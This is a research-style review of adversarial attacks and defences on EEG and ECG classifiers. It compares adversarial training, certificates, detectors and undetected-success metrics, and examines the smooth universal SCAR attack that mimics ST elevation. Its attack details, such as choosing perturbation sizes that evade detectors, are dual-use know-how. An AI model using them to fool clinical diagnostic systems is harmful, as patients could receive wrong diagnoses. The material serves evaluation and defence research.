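Suppose a linear classifier uses 401 voltage samples to distinguish two classes. One strong sample averages +100 µV in the first class and −100 µV in the second. The other 400 samples are weak, averaging +5 µV in the first class and −5 µV in the second. Every sample has independent noise with a standard deviation of 50 µV.

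The most accurate classifier on clean recordings uses all 401 samples, because the weak ones together carry as much information as the strong one. But an attack with ε = 10 µV can shift the average of every weak sample past zero to the other class's average, while the strong sample's average only falls from 100 to 90 µV. With enough data, adversarial training at 10 µV would therefore produce a classifier that ignores the weak samples. The table shows the accuracy of both classifiers under the worst perturbation of each size.

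| ε | All 401 samples | Strong sample only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| 1 µV | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| 3 µV | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 5 µV | 91.0% | 97.1% |
| 10 µV | 44.4% | 96.4% |

The trained classifier does worse on perturbations below 3 µV and better on larger ones. A real network's loss of clean accuracy depends on how much it relied on weak features and whether the perturbation budget used in training was large enough to make those features useless.

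### EEG: alignment before training

Li, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, wrote that nobody had yet designed a defence for EEG, and tested five general forms of adversarial training on three datasets. Later researchers tried to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by first making different people's recordings more alike. Euclidean alignment multiplies each trial X by a matrix computed from that person's own data:

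X̃ = R̄^(−1/2) X

R̄ is the person's average covariance matrix, which describes each channel's power and how the channels vary together. After alignment, everyone's channels have equal power and are uncorrelated on average. Alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT) trains the classifier on adversarial versions of the aligned trials. According to *SAFE*, ABAT improves accuracy on both clean and attacked EEG. Chen, Jia and Wu (2025) built a benchmark of defences around the same idea in *Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs*.

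Alignment also makes the same perturbation budget correspond to different voltages in different directions. For example, if two channels each have a standard deviation of 20 µV and their correlation is 0.9, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, have standard deviations of 27.6 and 6.3 µV. Alignment scales both to 1, so a perturbation of 0.05 in aligned units is 1.4 µV along the sum but only 0.3 µV along the difference. An evaluator who attacks aligned EEG should convert the perturbation back to microvolts before stating its size.

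*SAFE* aligned the data in all its comparisons, so its figures show how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean EEG even after alignment. The adversarial training examples used FGSM perturbations of 0.03 standard deviations, an SPR of about 30 dB. The table gives EEGNet's balanced accuracy on clean EEG from people who were not in the training data.

| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Full *SAFE* method |
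|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, six classes | 38.9% | 29.3% | 41.9% |
| Movement, four classes | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.5% |
| Movement, two classes | 77.5% | 74.9% | 78.1% |
| P300-type response, 10 people | 80.8% | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| P300-type response, 8 patients | 70.8% | 69.6% | 71.5% |

Adversarial training alone lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 9.6 percentage points on four datasets and raised it by 0.3 on the fifth. So alignment does not reliably remove the loss, at least for EEGNet on new people.

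The full method recovers the loss by also normalising each batch of trials with that batch's own mean and standard deviation, and by training the network to withstand small worst-case changes to its weights as well as its input. It keeps each person's EEG on their own device and shares only the trained weights. The next table shows what each part contributes in this setting. Each cell gives balanced accuracy on clean EEG, under white-box attacks and under black-box attacks, which see only the classifier's outputs. The white-box tests used budgets of 0.01 to 0.05 standard deviations, and the black-box tests used 0.01 to 0.1.

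| Defence | Movement, six classes | P300-type response, 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5%, 10.3%, 26.2% | 77.2%, 67.0%, 69.6% |
| Adversarial training | 26.1%, 20.3%, 25.5% | 79.2%, 72.6%, 73.9% |
| Batch normalisation | 42.3%, 12.9%, 40.9% | 81.2%, 71.0%, 79.5% |
| Full method | 41.9%, 27.8%, 41.3% | 81.6%, 75.1%, 80.4% |

On the six-class task, adversarial training alone gained 10 points under white-box attack but lost 9 on clean EEG, ending barely above the 16.7% expected from random guessing. The full method is clearly better, but it still lost a third of its balanced accuracy under white-box attack, which is more than the "minor" loss the paper describes. The results under attack are averages, so they don't show how far the defence shifted the curve of attack success against perturbation size.

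The black-box results need caution. With batch normalisation alone, black-box attacks hardly affected the network, but white-box attacks still pushed its accuracy below chance. The black-box attacks may have had little effect because the tests processed trials in batches of eight, and the normalisation makes each prediction depend on the other seven trials. An attack that searches by trial and error would then get inconsistent results. An evaluator could check this by fixing the normalisation mean and standard deviation before the attack starts.

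### ECG: the training examples matter

The ensemble study *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* found that adversarial training improved results on attacked single-lead ECGs at perturbation budgets (ε) from 10 to 100, with only a slight loss of clean accuracy. It also improved robustness on 12-lead ECGs, but the loss of clean accuracy was considerable. A faster alternative trained the networks to use different features from one another. This added about 10 minutes to the roughly 350 minutes of training per network and raised accuracy on single-lead recordings at ε = 50 and above.

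*CPR* compares the F1 scores of several defences against smooth perturbations on PTB-XL. Its own method splits a recording into two internal representations, one for the P wave, QRS complex and T wave and one for the background, and bases the diagnosis on the first.

| Defence | Clean | Smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing of the input | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, which removes noise | 0.801 | 0.384 |
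| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| *CPR* | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on smooth attacks | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Adversarial training worked best and barely reduced performance on clean recordings. It had an advantage because the network was trained on the type of attack used in the test, which is why the paper calls it an oracle. Median smoothing barely helped, as one would expect against a perturbation that is already smooth. CardioDefense made the network easier to fool. The paper's explanation is that noise removal leaves smooth perturbations intact, which would explain why the defence didn't help, but not the loss of 0.15.

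*CPR* proposes its method as an alternative to computationally intensive adversarial training, but the method also trains on one-step adversarial examples. Its emphasis on the heartbeat's waves explains little of the gain. In a separate comparison, the full method scored 0.613 under attack, and a version that separated the two representations without the wave-based constraint scored 0.608. The paper also offers a proof that perturbations outside the waves don't affect the diagnosis. The proof treats the network as linear, with separate weights for each position, whereas a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere. Even if the proof held, an attacker could still perturb the waves. The table doesn't give an attack budget, so the results rank the defences at a single unknown perturbation size.

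Jia and Liao tested whether training on one kind of perturbation protects against another. Training on PGD examples gave 90.2% robustness against their large smooth perturbations, which reach 0.1 mV on some leads and 0.2 mV on others. Training on the smooth perturbations gave 2.98% robustness against PGD, no better than the 4.1% of an undefended network. Training on a mixture of both gave 90.2% robustness and 71.2% clean accuracy.

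Robustness in these results may be the share of predictions that the attack fails to change. It is probably not accuracy under attack, because the mixed method's robustness (90.2%) is higher than its clean accuracy (71.2%). If the attack also leaves 90.2% of the correct predictions unchanged, the mixed method's accuracy under attack is about 0.902 × 71.2% = 64%.

Jia and Liao don't state the training budgets. If the PGD training budget was 0.2 mV or more, the asymmetry has a simple explanation, because that budget allows every smooth perturbation, while the smooth set contains almost none of the jagged ones. If the budget was 10 µV, as in the PGD attack they plot for comparison, the network resisted perturbations 10 to 20 times larger than any it had trained on, which would be much more surprising.

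The smooth attack is also universal, which may matter more than its smoothness. A network trained on it could learn to ignore one fixed pattern without becoming robust in general. PGD computes a new perturbation for every recording, so the network must learn to resist perturbations in many directions. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could train a network on smooth perturbations fitted to each recording and then test it with PGD.

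Training on such large perturbations also has a clinical risk. The smooth pattern resembles the raised ST segment of a heart attack, and the network is trained to keep its original answer when the pattern is added. Since cardiologists look for ST shifts of about 0.1 mV, a network that learns to disregard shifts of 0.2 mV may miss real heart attacks. This might not show in overall clean accuracy, so the evaluator should compare the network's sensitivity to heart attacks before and after training.

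### What a certificate proves

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is safe, because a better attack might succeed. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a given size. One common kind uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast the classifier's scores can change. If m(x) is the list of class scores, then for any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε:

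‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖₂ ≤ Lε

The answer changes only if another class's score overtakes the correct one. The margin γ is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. When the list of scores moves by Lε, the difference between any two scores can change by at most √2 · Lε, which happens when one rises and the other falls by equal amounts. The answer is therefore guaranteed only if:

γ > √2 · Lε

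Bindra checked both inequalities on EEGNet. The scores satisfied the first inequality for all nine people at every budget, even as accuracy under PGD fell from 59.4% to 3.0%. But at every nonzero budget, including the smallest, 0.05, no correctly classified recording had a large enough margin to satisfy the second.

These results are consistent. Suppose L = 1,000 and a recording has a margin of 3. At ε = 0.05, the first inequality allows the scores to move by up to 50. If an attack moves them by 4, the check passes easily, but the difference between two scores can change by as much as 5.7, which exceeds the margin and can reverse the answer. Guaranteeing the answer at ε = 0.05 would require a margin above 71, and a margin of 3 guarantees it only up to ε = 0.002.

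If L is a valid limit, the inequality in the first check holds for every input and every network, including one that guesses at random, so a failure would only have revealed a mistake in calculating L. A report that a certificate "passed" should therefore specify which inequality was tested and give the share of recordings that satisfy the inequality that includes the margin.

L was so large because Bindra multiplied the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. Five layers that can each stretch their input by a factor of 4 give L = 1,024, although a perturbation is unlikely to lie in the most sensitive direction of every layer. Bindra acknowledges that the limit is loose and proposes tighter estimates that hold only near real recordings.

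At ε = 0.05, EEGNet's true robust accuracy on these recordings is between 0%, the lower bound from the certificate, and 53.7%, its accuracy under the PGD attack. A tighter certificate or a stronger attack would narrow this range.

Some networks have a small Lipschitz constant by design. The classifier in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) ends with units that compute ‖v − w‖∞ + b, the largest absolute difference between the incoming features v and the stored weights w, plus a constant b. If no feature changes by more than ε, no unit's output can change by more than ε. The convolutional layers that compute the features have no such limit, so they may turn a small change in the ECG into a large change in the features.

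The evidence for this network's robustness therefore comes from attacks. Its headline scores, 91.03% on single heartbeats and 83.01% on multi-lead recordings, are clean accuracy multiplied by average accuracy over a range of PGD budgets, so neither is the accuracy at a particular budget. If clean accuracy on the heartbeats were 98%, the average under attack would be 92.9%. Accuracy could then have stayed at 98% up to ε = 0.2 and fallen steadily to 67% at 0.3, the largest budget. The network also had adversarial training, so the scores don't show how much the special units contributed.

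Randomised smoothing, one of the defences in the *CPR* table, gives a different kind of certificate. It adds random noise to many copies of a recording, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share p of the noisy copies get that answer, no perturbation with an L2 norm below σ · z(p) can change the answer, where z is again the inverse of the normal distribution function.

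For the 30-second ECG with 9,000 samples, if the noise is 50 µV and 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, no perturbation with an L2 norm up to 116 µV can change the answer. That is 1.2 µV per sample if the perturbation is spread evenly. Extending the guarantee to changes of ±10 µV at every sample would take noise of about 408 µV, twice the ECG's standard deviation. *CPR* says it matches the "certified robustness" of this method, but the matching figures are F1 scores under one attack, and *CPR* provides no comparable guarantee.

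### Can training and detection share the work?

Chen and Wu suggested using adversarial training against small perturbations and detection against large ones. Their own data give this idea some support. The CW perturbations, which were the hardest to detect, had RMS amplitudes of 0.005 to 0.012 standard deviations, well below the 0.03 at which *SAFE* trained its networks. However, individual samples in a CW perturbation may exceed 0.03.

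Against a trained network, however, CW would produce larger perturbations, which might be easier to detect. Training also changes the internal features that two of Chen and Wu's three detectors rely on, so AUCs measured on an undefended network may not hold for a trained one. The defender would have to refit the detectors and test them again on the trained network.

Whether the other half of the suggestion holds depends on the detector. Some detectors, like the ordinary single-lead ECG ensemble described earlier, do no better on larger perturbations. *SAFE* mentions earlier work by Gunawardena and colleagues that combined training with detection and improved resistance to black-box attacks. White-box attacks that also try to avoid the detector would be a harder test.

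### The gap between tolerated and detected sizes

Whether the two defences cover every size depends on two measurements, which should use the same unit and the same attack:

- the tolerated size T, the largest perturbation at which the attack success rate stays below a chosen limit, such as 10%
- the detected size D, the smallest perturbation from which the detector catches a chosen share of attacks, such as 90%, at a stated false-positive rate

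gap = 20 log₁₀(D / T), in decibels

The classifier tolerates perturbations up to size T, and the detector works from size D. If D is larger than T, perturbations between the two sizes can fool the classifier more often than the limit allows and escape the detector more often than planned. For example, if T is 3 µV and D is 12 µV, the gap is 12 dB. If adversarial training raises T to 8 µV and leaves D unchanged, the gap shrinks to 3.5 dB. If the retrained network's features also make detection harder and D rises to 20 µV, the gap is 8 dB.

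Chen and Wu's results allow a rough estimate of the gap between T and D for an undefended EEGNet that classifies imagined movement. CW fooled the network almost every time with an average RMS amplitude of 0.005 standard deviations, so T is probably smaller than that. At 0.1 standard deviations, the better detectors had an AUC of 0.92 for FGSM. Under the equal-spread model from the detection section, they would catch about 37% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, so D is probably larger than 0.1. The gap is then at least 26 dB, a factor of about 20 in amplitude. If training made the network tolerate 0.03 standard deviations and left detection unchanged, more than 10 dB would remain. The estimate mixes two attack methods, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

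*Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* comes close to measuring the gap, because it evaluates accuracy and uncertainty on the same attacked ECGs at several perturbation budgets. It reports the share of recordings that the ensemble either classifies correctly with certainty or misclassifies but marks as uncertain. This share is averaged over all uncertainty thresholds, so it doesn't give D at a fixed false-positive rate. With the ensemble's individual outputs, an evaluator could choose the threshold that flags 1% of correctly classified clean recordings, then calculate T and D from the existing attacks. Finding D for an attacker who knows about the detector would require new attacks that try to change the diagnosis while keeping the uncertainty below that threshold.

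## How to compare attacks on size, success and detectability together

An attack on a system with a detector has to change the classifier's answer and escape the detector. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) counts an attack as successful only if it does both, and notes that earlier work on detection had measured the two separately. Separate rates don't show whether the attacks that fooled the classifier are the ones the detector caught.

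### Undetected success

Undetected success puts both conditions into one rate:

undetected success = recordings correct before the attack, wrong after it and not flagged / recordings correct before it

*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) introduced nearly the same measure for images, called the "undetected rate", with all attacks in the denominator. It argues that a detection rate alone is insufficient because a detector doesn't have to catch attacks that fail.

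Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 70 of 100 ECGs, and the detector flags 60 of the 100. If the 40 unflagged ECGs all fooled the classifier, undetected success is 40%. If all 60 flagged ECGs fooled it, only 10 successes escaped, and undetected success is 10%. For a success rate s and a detection rate d on the same recordings:

max(0, s − d) ≤ undetected success ≤ min(s, 1 − d)

If 70% of attacks succeed and 40% escape detection, multiplying the two gives an undetected success rate of 28%. This is correct only if the detector catches successful and failed attacks equally often. Chen and Wu's transfer attacks suggest that failed attacks can be harder to detect, in which case the true rate is below 28%.

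Multiplying the success rate by the detector's miss rate gives the exact rate of undetected success if the miss rate is measured only on successful attacks. *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (2020) measures it this way. If the detector in the example catches 75% of the 70 successes, undetected success is 70% × 25% = 17.5%. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) also multiplies the two rates, which is valid under the same condition.

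The threshold also has to stay the same for every attack. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) reports a "joint success rate" at the threshold where that rate equals the share of clean inputs the detector rejects. This gives one number per attack, but each attack has its own threshold and false-alarm rate. A joint success rate of 20% would mean that the detector also rejects 20% of clean inputs, or 8,640 two-second windows a day.

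### Running the comparison

1. Fix what the attacker knows about the classifier and the detector, and how much data the attacker has. Test an attacker who also tries to evade the detector separately.
2. Set the detector's threshold on clean recordings from people who are in neither the training set nor the attack test. State the false-alarm rate and keep the threshold for every attack and size.
3. Choose at least five sizes, spaced by a factor of about two, starting where the attack hardly ever works.
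4. Run every attack at every size on the same recordings. Add random noise with the same RMS amplitude and frequency content as a control.
5. For each recording, save the size actually produced, the classifier's answers before and after, and the detector's score. For a random sample, also get a clinician's diagnosis of the altered trace.
6. Plot success, detection among successful attacks, and undetected success against size, with intervals.

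*SW-ProxyCE* follows the first step by giving the attacker 20 labelled recordings per class at all three budgets. Balanced accuracy fell with each increase in ε in 35 of its 36 combinations. In the other, accuracy was 1.4% at ε = 0.10 but 13.9% at ε = 0.20, so a plot should also show the lowest accuracy reached at or below each budget.

The intervals should account for every attack having run on the same people. Mohammadi and Zarei recomputed all 37 of their test settings on each resampled group of people, so their intervals describe changes within the same people. Suppose attack A achieves undetected success on 208 of 400 recordings, one per person, and attack B on 172, with both succeeding undetected on 158 of them. The difference in success rate is 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13. Treating the results as two separate samples would give a wider interval, 2 to 16.

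If the evaluator picks the perturbation size with the highest undetected success, that measured success is partly due to luck. Testing the chosen size on a second set of recordings gives a fairer estimate.

### A peak at a middle amplitude

This table compares a jagged and a smooth attack, using invented numbers and a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%. "Caught" is the share of successful attacks that the detector flags.

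| L∞ limit | Jagged: success, caught | Jagged: undetected success | Smooth: success, caught | Smooth: undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 µV | 10%, 2% | 10% | 4%, 1% | 4% |
| 5 µV | 35%, 6% | 33% | 18%, 2% | 18% |
| 10 µV | 65%, 20% | 52% | 45%, 5% | 43% |
| 20 µV | 88%, 55% | 40% | 75%, 15% | 64% |
| 40 µV | 98%, 92% | 8% | 95%, 50% | 48% |

The jagged attack's rate of undetected success peaks at 10 µV. Increasing the perturbation from 5 to 10 µV multiplies the attack's success rate by 1.86 and the share of successes that go undetected by 0.85, so undetected success rises. Increasing it from 10 to 20 µV multiplies them by 1.35 and 0.56, so undetected success falls. This peak doesn't occur if the detector is no better at detecting larger perturbations, as with the ordinary single-lead ECG ensemble described earlier.

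Tested only at 40 µV, the jagged attack would succeed undetected 8% of the time, but an attacker allowed up to 40 µV could use 10 µV instead and succeed undetected 52% of the time. An attacker who can run both the classifier and the detector could do even better by choosing the perturbation size separately for each recording.

One attack dominates another if it is at least as good for the attacker on size, success and detection, and better on at least one of them. At equal sizes, neither attack in the table dominates, because at every size the jagged one fools the classifier more often and the smooth one evades the detector more often. With this detector and false-alarm rate, undetected success is higher for the jagged attack up to 10 µV and for the smooth attack from 20 µV.

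The smooth attack at 20 µV also succeeds more often and is detected less often than the jagged attack at 10 µV, but it is twice as large. The larger size is a disadvantage in itself if it might alter the correct diagnosis or if the attacker's equipment can't produce it. Otherwise, size matters only because it makes detection more likely, and the table already includes detection.

Published results are sometimes enough to rank two attacks even when one success rate is missing. Han and colleagues report a 74% success rate for their smooth attack but no rate for ordinary PGD. By the earlier estimate from their reader scores, a clinician who wrongly flags 5% of clean traces would catch 11% of the smooth attacks and 75% of the ordinary ones. Undetected success is then at least 63% for the smooth attack and at most 25% for ordinary PGD, even if PGD always fools the network. The smooth attack still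 leads, at 55% or more against 47% or less, if we take the end of each reader score's 95% interval that is less favourable to it. The ranking depends on two clinicians and on a model of how they judge single traces.

### SCAR: one smooth pattern for every ECG

SCAR, the attack that Jia and Liao published in December 2025, is one of the few on ECG with a published amplitude sweep. It computes a single pattern v and adds it to every recording. Each update is:

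v ← clip(v + α · g′ / ‖g′‖₂)

Here g is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to v, and g′ is that gradient after a 15 Hz low-pass filter and smoothing over 25 samples, about 50 milliseconds. The clip enforces the limits given earlier, 0.1 mV on the limb leads and V1, and 0.2 mV on V2 to V6. Because v accumulates gradients from many ECGs, it keeps changes that work on many of them.

Jia and Liao varied the perturbation limit on leads V2 to V6 from 0.02 to 0.60 mV and chose 0.2 mV, which they call a "Golden Elbow". At that limit they report success above 90% and a structural similarity above 0.93, where 1 means identical signals. But a bend in two curves with different vertical axes doesn't identify a best setting unless the evaluator first decides how much similarity to give up for a given gain in success.

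The sweep also covers a narrower range of total perturbation sizes than the chest limits suggest, because the limit on the other seven leads stayed at 0.1 mV. If every sample reaches its limit, raising the chest limit tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2 mV, increases the L2 norm over all twelve leads by a factor of only 1.9. The full thirtyfold range increases it by a factor of 5.1. The sweep therefore doesn't test how SCAR performs when the whole perturbation is small.

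In their main results, Jia and Liao compare SCAR with a universal version of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest step across the decision boundary. They gave DeepFool the same amplitude limits as SCAR but filtered its pattern only after computing it. They computed both patterns using a convolutional network trained on PTB-XL.

| Target | Filtered DeepFool | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Source network, PTB-XL | 80.27% | 82.46% |
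| ResNet, PTB-XL | 16.60% | 58.09% |
| Convolution–transformer hybrid, PTB-XL | 34.78% | 30.95% |
| Convolutional network, CPSC2018 | 25.26% | 29.20% |
| Convolutional network, Chapman-Shaoxing | 31.12% | 35.38% |

The source network's 82.46% doesn't match the sweep's figure of more than 90%, although the stated limits are the same. Jia and Liao don't explain the difference, which may come from different samples of recordings or different ways of counting. The table's caption calls its figures a "fooling rate", a term that often covers every changed answer, including wrong answers that the attack corrected. The 82.46% is the better figure to quote because it has a comparison beside it.

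SCAR's advantage in transfer comes almost entirely from the ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers. Across all four transfer targets, SCAR averages 38% and DeepFool 27%. Without the ResNet, the averages are 32% and 30%. The abstract says the baseline collapses to about 16% on transfer tasks, but that is its result on only one of the four targets. The paper gives no intervals for these results, so the differences of about 4 points on the other three targets may not be meaningful.

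The success rate also depends on the recordings used to compute the pattern. A pattern from the Chapman-Shaoxing collection had a success rate of only 8.41% on CPSC2018. Jia and Liao think that noise in the Chapman-Shaoxing recordings made the network insensitive to small local changes, which is plausible but untested. There is also no comparison with a random smooth pattern under the same limits, which might change many classifications by itself at 0.2 mV.

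### Similarity is not detection

Structural similarity compares the means, variances and correlation of two signals. Its usual formula contains small constants to prevent division by zero. If these are negligible, the perturbation has a mean of zero and doesn't correlate with the ECG, and the score covers the whole trace at once, then:

similarity = 2 / (2 + r), where r = perturbation power / signal power

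A similarity of 0.93 then allows r = 0.15, an SPR of only 8.2 dB. On an ECG with a standard deviation of 200 µV, that is a perturbation of 78 µV RMS, which would be obvious if it were jagged. Jia and Liao don't give the settings behind their score, so SCAR's actual SPR may differ. Even so, a score of 0.93 is too low to imply that a change is hard to see.

Under the same assumptions, a slow wave and a jagged zigzag of equal power get the same similarity score, though they look very different. The score also requires the original recording, which a clinician or a deployed detector rarely has. Another clean ECG from the same patient could score low because its beats fall at different times, even though nobody would have reason to flag it.

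Jia and Liao ran no detector on the attacked ECGs and give no reader scores. They report that lowering the filter's cutoff from 15 to 5 Hz makes the pattern visually indistinguishable, but do not give the success rate at 5 Hz. How often SCAR succeeds without being detected is therefore unknown at every amplitude.

### When the correct reading changes

According to Jia and Liao, 90.2% of SCAR's successful attacks make the classifier report a heart attack, because the pattern raises the ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave). A real heart attack can also raise this segment. If a cardiologist reading the altered trace would also suspect a heart attack, the correct label has changed, so the recording doesn't count as a successful attack.

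The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), from the main international cardiology societies, gives thresholds for new ST elevation in patients with suspected heart attacks. At least two neighbouring leads must reach these thresholds.

| Leads and patients | Threshold | SCAR's limit |
|---|---|---|
| V2–V3, men under 40 | 0.25 mV | 0.2 mV |
| V2–V3, men 40 and over | 0.2 mV | 0.2 mV |
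| V2–V3, women | 0.15 mV | 0.2 mV |
| V4–V6, everyone | 0.1 mV | 0.2 mV |
| Limb leads and V1, everyone | 0.1 mV | 0.1 mV |

SCAR's limit on V4 to V6 is twice the threshold, so the pattern could produce a diagnostic elevation in any patient, including men under 40. Whether it does depends on the pattern's size at the J point, where the QRS complex ends and cardiologists measure the elevation, and the limits give only the largest possible value. ST elevation also has other causes, such as inflammation around the heart, so some cardiologists might read the altered trace differently.

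These cases could account for most of SCAR's reported success. The success rate on the source network stays at 82% if a cardiologist would agree with none of the heart-attack answers, but falls to about 8% if a cardiologist would agree with all of them, because only 9.8% of the successes would remain. Finding the true rate within that range requires blinded diagnoses of the altered traces.

For a normal ECG that an attacker tries to turn into a heart attack, there are four main outcomes:

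| Classifier's answer | Cardiologist's reading of the altered trace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Normal | Successful adversarial attack |
| Heart attack | Heart attack | Forged recording, read correctly |
| Normal | Heart attack | Forged recording that the classifier missed |
| Normal | Normal | Failed attack |

A forged recording can still harm the patient, and it may be more dangerous than an adversarial perturbation because it would mislead the cardiologist as well as the classifier. But protecting against it requires checking where the recording came from or using other evidence, such as a blood test.

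The same problem arises with images. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports the undetected rate together with the false-positive rate, and also reports what people saw in the undetected images. The defence aims to ensure that attackers can evade the detector only with images that really look like the target class. The paper calls such attacks "deflected" and counts them as successes for the defence.

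An evaluator can reduce the problem by setting a separate perturbation limit for the ST segment. The limit should be below 0.05 mV (50 µV), because new horizontal or downward-sloping ST depression of that size in two neighbouring leads can also suggest a lack of blood supply to the heart. A 10 µV budget is a fifth of that, but it could still move an ST segment across a strictly applied threshold if the segment is already close to it, so the evaluator may want to analyse borderline recordings separately.

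### What other single numbers hide

Some researchers combine success and size in a weighted score. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, an attacker alters a stolen EEG recording so that a login system accepts it as another person's. The attack algorithm learns which of eight kinds of change to use by maximising the average of:

score = (1 − λ) · (1 if accepted, 0 if rejected) + λ · (1 − ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂)

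The weight λ is 0.3, so an increase of 0.1 in relative amplitude lowers the score as much as a fall of 4.3 percentage points in the acceptance rate. An attack that works 50% of the time at a relative amplitude of 0.10 scores 0.62, and so does one that works 60% of the time at 0.33, although their SPRs differ greatly (20 and 9.5 dB). The score does not include detectability. Varying λ from 0 to 0.5 changed the rate of false acceptances by at most 7.3 percentage points, so the choice of weight had little effect on the attack's success in that study.

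The smallest successful size depends on how often the attack has to succeed. For instance, the amplitudes of Ono and colleagues' two adversarial beats aren't directly comparable because the required success rates differed. The smallest size also doesn't show how quickly success rises with larger perturbations, or whether a detector would catch the attack at that size.

Success at a fixed SPR is easier to compare, but an average can hide large differences between people, as with the speller attacks in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*. The SPR does not describe the perturbation's shape. *ECGGuard* recommends also measuring the effect on each class in patients who were not in the training data, because rare heart rhythms are especially sensitive.

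Success alone can't separate attacks that nearly always work, such as those that Chen and colleagues compared.

Undetected success gives the same weight to a missed heart attack and a harmless mislabelling, and it applies only to the detector and threshold tested. An attack with 30% undetected success against a spectral check might have 5% against a clinician, or the reverse. The measure also excludes the burden of the detector's false alarms, which the report has to state beside it.

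### Studies that vary size and measure both outcomes

Few studies do this, and fewer report success and detection jointly. In cancer imaging, *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* found that larger perturbations fooled the classifiers more often and were also easier to detect. When both rise with size, undetected success can peak at a middle size. However, separate curves for success and detection give only the upper and lower limits described above, not the location of a peak.

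For ECG, the ensemble study discussed at the end of the previous section comes closest to this comparison, but it averages its results over all uncertainty thresholds, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeed undetected at a chosen false-alarm rate.

For EEG, Mohammadi and Zarei compared each change in a seizure detector's F1 score with the change in its dropout certainty. FGSM materially lowered F1 in 19 settings on the two detectors that have dropout. Average certainty did not change significantly in 16 of these and rose in the other three, so a warning based on falling certainty would have missed all 19. The F1 scores came from everyone in each dataset, but the certainty figures came from only the first ten people, and neither used a threshold with a fixed false-alarm rate.

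The code, the trained EEGNet weights and the run records are public, so another group could fill this gap. It would need to run the dropout passes on everyone's EEG, set a threshold using clean EEG from separate people, and count the seizures that the detector found before the attack but missed afterwards without a warning. To locate a peak, it would also need to test perturbation budgets such as 0.02 and 0.03, which lie in the untested range where EEGNet's detections fell sharply.
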